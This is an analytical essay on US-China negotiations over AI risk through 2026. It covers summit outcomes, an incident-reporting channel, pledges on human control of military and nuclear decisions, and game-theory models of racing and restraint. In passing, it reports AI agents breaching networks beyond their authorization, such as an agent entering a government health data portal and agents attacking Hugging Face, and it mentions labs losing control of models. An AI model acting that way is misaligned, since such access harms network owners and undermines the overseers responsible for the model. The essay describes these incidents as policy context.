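Now suppose the state takes two small steps, each a tenth of full restraint, before committing to the rest, and returns to racing as soon as the rival fails to match it. A sincere rival always matches. A rival that plans to race matches each small step 60% of the time to appear sincere, then races once the state commits to the rest. If gains and losses are proportional to the size of each step, the plan has an expected gain of 0.3. A rival that fails to match a small step does little damage, and after two matched steps the state's confidence that the rival is sincere has risen to 65%.

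Testing a rival with small steps works only if some racing states stop matching them. If a deceptive rival always matched the steps, the state would learn nothing from them, and the plan would have an expected loss of 0.04. The steps must therefore be small enough for a cautious government to risk, but demanding enough that a racing government might refuse.

Joint testing of verification equipment could be one of the first steps. Scientists from rival states spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends much shorter rounds of testing for AI, in which government agencies, companies and independent scientists measure what each tool detects and what information it leaks. A failed test would do far less harm than a failed treaty, and each side would learn whether the other was willing to have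 its own equipment examined.

Small steps also let governments cooperate on one subject while they fight over another. The American proposal for an AI incident channel left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Before the November summit, US officials also planned talks on sharing methods for testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that such efforts will produce a flexible set of technical and political channels over at least one to two years, instead of a single arms-control treaty.

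That timetable could be too slow if AI advances quickly. The example above also assumes that cheating on a small step brings only a small advantage. If a single secret training run could produce a decisive lead, a racing state would have good reason to keep every minor promise until that run was ready.

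## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The two governments have taken only small steps. Between November 2023 and early December 2026 they agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They did not agree to limit how fast either country develops AI.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

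When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the leaders authorised further talks between officials, and Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency channel.

Those officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. The Chinese delegation treated this as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability. The newspaper names only American officials, so this is largely one side's account of why the talks stalled.

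The account is plausible, though, because the two sides had little to trade. The Americans were offering to reduce a danger that the Chinese hardly believed in, while the Chinese wanted relief from controls that Washington went on to tighten that December. In RAND's terms, Beijing was acting as if K, the shared cost of racing, was low, and a government that believes this has little reason to hold back.

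In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording still allows AI to process warning data or recommend targets, as long as a person makes the final decision. It is therefore narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how people often describe it.

Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal". He says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but that it did not seem very interested.

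### How the talks resumed

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed that it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems on a scale that alarmed both governments. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May. A senior American official said the White House wanted one but had not decided what form it should take.

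The visit produced no signed agreement on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). But it produced a phrase that Chinese officials have used since, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi explains this as a relationship based mainly on cooperation, with moderate competition and manageable differences. This is much looser than the military meaning of strategic stability.

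Xi visited the White House on 24 September. He told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which sounds like an objection to chip controls. He also called for humans to keep control of the technology. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The governments published the results over the next two days. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical. Both versions establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to AI and promises the exchange "in November 2026". Neither passage defines an incident or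 sets a deadline for reporting one.

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An existing working group on that subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the AI dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would go further than the incident channel, because it concerns models that have not yet caused any trouble. He also warned that nobody should "harbour illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

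### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The governments' published statements about AI after the meeting were much more modest than what American officials said.

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not a joint commitment. It records both sides agreeing to an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability", but does not mention what the plan would contain on AI.

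The two governments could agree on a common text when they wanted one. The same day, they and Russia issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) found the American and Chinese versions identical except for Xi's title. None of the declaration's four points concerns AI.

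Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he applies it first to "any military decisions that SI makes" and then to "major military actions". This matters because a cyber operation against a data centre might count as a military decision but not as a major action. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approved each of a machine's recommendations within seconds would be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders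 under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

On the same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to NPR's report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026).

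At the summit, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. His two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but would accept an arrangement between the two leading countries. But he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he believes second place is worth very little, he has a strong reason to reject any guardrail that would slow American companies. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead.

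By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue. They may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they promised for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the commitments are worth

| Commitment | Does it limit development? | Can the other side check it? | What does a state lose by complying alone? | Does it make the next step easier? |
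|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | No | Hardly, because it concerns procedures inside secret command systems | Very little | Somewhat, as a precedent |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | No | Yes, since both sides know whether they have met | Little, unless it reveals too much | Yes, if technical experts take part |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | No, it manages accidents | Partly, when the victim can detect the incident | Some embarrassment and secrecy | Yes, if it leads to reporting rules at home |
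| Humans in military decisions (November 2026, unwritten) | No, but it could limit use | No | Possibly a great deal in a fast-moving war | Only if the two sides define it |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026, announced by Trump) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The nuclear pledge was easy to make because restraint is close to each state's best choice whatever the other does. Few leaders would risk letting a machine start a nuclear war, even if a rival did. The main exception would be a government so afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike that it wanted to retaliate automatically.

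In conventional and cyber operations, unlike nuclear ones, automation is a strategic complement, meaning that each side has more reason to automate if the other does. If one side's systems respond within seconds and the other's wait for an officer, the slower side may lose its defences before the officer decides what to do. Liao says China's military already wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. The military pledge therefore needs checking much more than the nuclear one does, but it has no written text or method of inspection.

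### Why a warning is easier to agree than a slowdown

A state gives its rival an advantage if it slows down alone, but it can benefit from reporting an accident even if its rival never would, because the report may prevent retaliation.

Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese network by mistake. Warning China would do the United States 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and Chinese retaliation would do it 20. The warning is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of retaliation by more than five percentage points, whether or not China would send a warning if the roles were reversed.

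An agreement still helps, because someone has to receive the warning and decide whether to believe it. In the earlier example of a tense period, Chinese officials who detect an intrusion put the chance of a deliberate attack at 53%. If Washington promptly reports 90% of accidents but would also send a false report to cover 20% of deliberate attacks, a report lowers the officials' estimate to 20%, while silence raises it to 90%.

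A channel could make some accidents more dangerous, because silence is more alarming when a warning is expected. If Beijing had expected a prompt warning about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it might have taken OpenAI's nine-day delay in tracing the attack to its own agents as evidence of guilt.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and probably employ technical staff to do it. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Australia has already reported a cross-border intrusion, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

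Other specialists interviewed by VOA have different views on which incidents the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. She adds that a warning should reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems.

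A Chinese proposal by Liu Chong calls for shared terms for AI risks and agreed levels of response. Without shared terms, an American official might report "anomalous agent behaviour" and a Chinese official might read it as an admission of hacking. Agreed levels could also reduce pressure during a crisis. A minor intrusion might require only a message between technical staff, while one that reached a power grid would require a call between ministers.

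The channel will probably work best for accidents the victim can see. An American laboratory that briefly lost control of a model on its own servers would have little reason to tell China, which would not know anything had happened. Such near misses could reveal more about the danger of advanced AI than another break-in would, but reporting them would also reveal how capable the model was.

A good communication channel could make racing slightly more attractive. RAND's shared cost, K, includes instability between great powers, which better communication should reduce. If the reward for racing, R, is 1.6 and the channel lowers K from 1.8 to 1.4, the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, and joint restraint is no longer an equilibrium. If the two states had been holding back and began racing, each payoff would fall from 6 to 4.6. If they were racing anyway, each would gain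 0.4. The situation in 2026 is closer to a race, so the channel is probably worth having, but it does not replace a limit on development.

### Why the two governments changed course

Shared alarm at new capabilities is the explanation with the most direct support. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in May named Mythos as the reason for the renewed contact, and Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within weeks. The agreement on incidents also came two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Trump was facing growing technology outages at home when he announced joint guardrails in November, and had replaced the White House's cyber director because of them, according to KJZZ.

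Alarm also helps explain what the governments agreed on. Both were worried about cyberattacks and accidents, and an incident channel addresses those worries whether or not either government believes in an intelligence explosion. But alarm did not lead to a signed agreement in May, soon after Mythos appeared, and in September Trump was still resisting new guardrails.

The trade truce is a second explanation. The Washington think tank CSIS judges in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The two governments have also handled AI and trade together. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The treasury secretary has spoken about the dialogue more than any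 other American. Ng lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the year's first two summits, alongside a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

If trade is the main reason, Beijing may see AI talks partly as a way to keep Washington friendly. That would explain why it kept calling for cooperation on AI safety after the November chip rule. In Geneva, by contrast, Chinese officials used a meeting on AI safety to complain about export controls. They may now care more about AI safety or have more to lose from a quarrel.

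The third explanation is the personal relationship between the two leaders. Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and Trump told him that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing attributes the latest chip restrictions to divisions within the Trump administration, which gives Xi a reason to cultivate Trump himself. If the two countries are relying on this relationship, that would also explain why the military pledge rests on what the leaders reportedly told each other.

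But the leaders' friendship does not explain why AI was on the agenda, and it did not prevent the chip rule. The most likely explanation combines all three. Alarm made AI accidents worth discussing, officials were already meeting for the trade talks, and the friendship let the leaders claim progress without settling the details.

The three explanations lead to different expectations about how long cooperation will last. If both governments have raised their estimate of K, cooperation on AI could outlast a trade dispute. If AI is mainly part of a trade bargain, the talks could stop when the truce ends on 10 January 2027, unless the leaders extend it. If the talks depend on Trump, they have about two years left.

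### How much further the talks can go

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States doesn't want to give up its lead and China doesn't want to accept being behind. McGuire still sees some value in dialogue, because it could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

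The Shenzhen meeting mostly supports his view. It produced no new written commitment on AI, even though the leaders were on unusually good terms and Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Washington also believes in hindsight that some earlier agreements with China, such as the one on its entry to the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times suggests that AI talks could follow the same pattern, with Beijing saying it is behind and obtaining concessions. Daniel Remler, who joined the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the newspaper that he doubts China's claims to be uninterested in AGI, and urged the administration to approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations". Sullivan describes similar suspicions on the Chinese side, so each side fears that the other wants an agreement mainly to extract concessions.

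The best argument against McGuire is that American policy changed more in 2026 than most specialists expected. In May, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later the two governments had set up a dialogue, and by November Trump was promising joint guardrails. His promise may come to nothing, but he had earlier called warnings about AI a "hoax" and now had to explain what he and Xi would do about them.

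Incident reporting could also give Washington more to offer in talks about testing. To warn China reliably, it would need American companies to report their accidents to it, which no federal law specifically requires. It would then know more about the dangers of American systems. The two militaries have used a similar approach at sea, meeting every year to review the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Those rules don't limit the size of either navy, and the meetings have not stopped the naval build-up. AI talks could follow the same pattern, with regular meetings about accidents while both countries continue to race.
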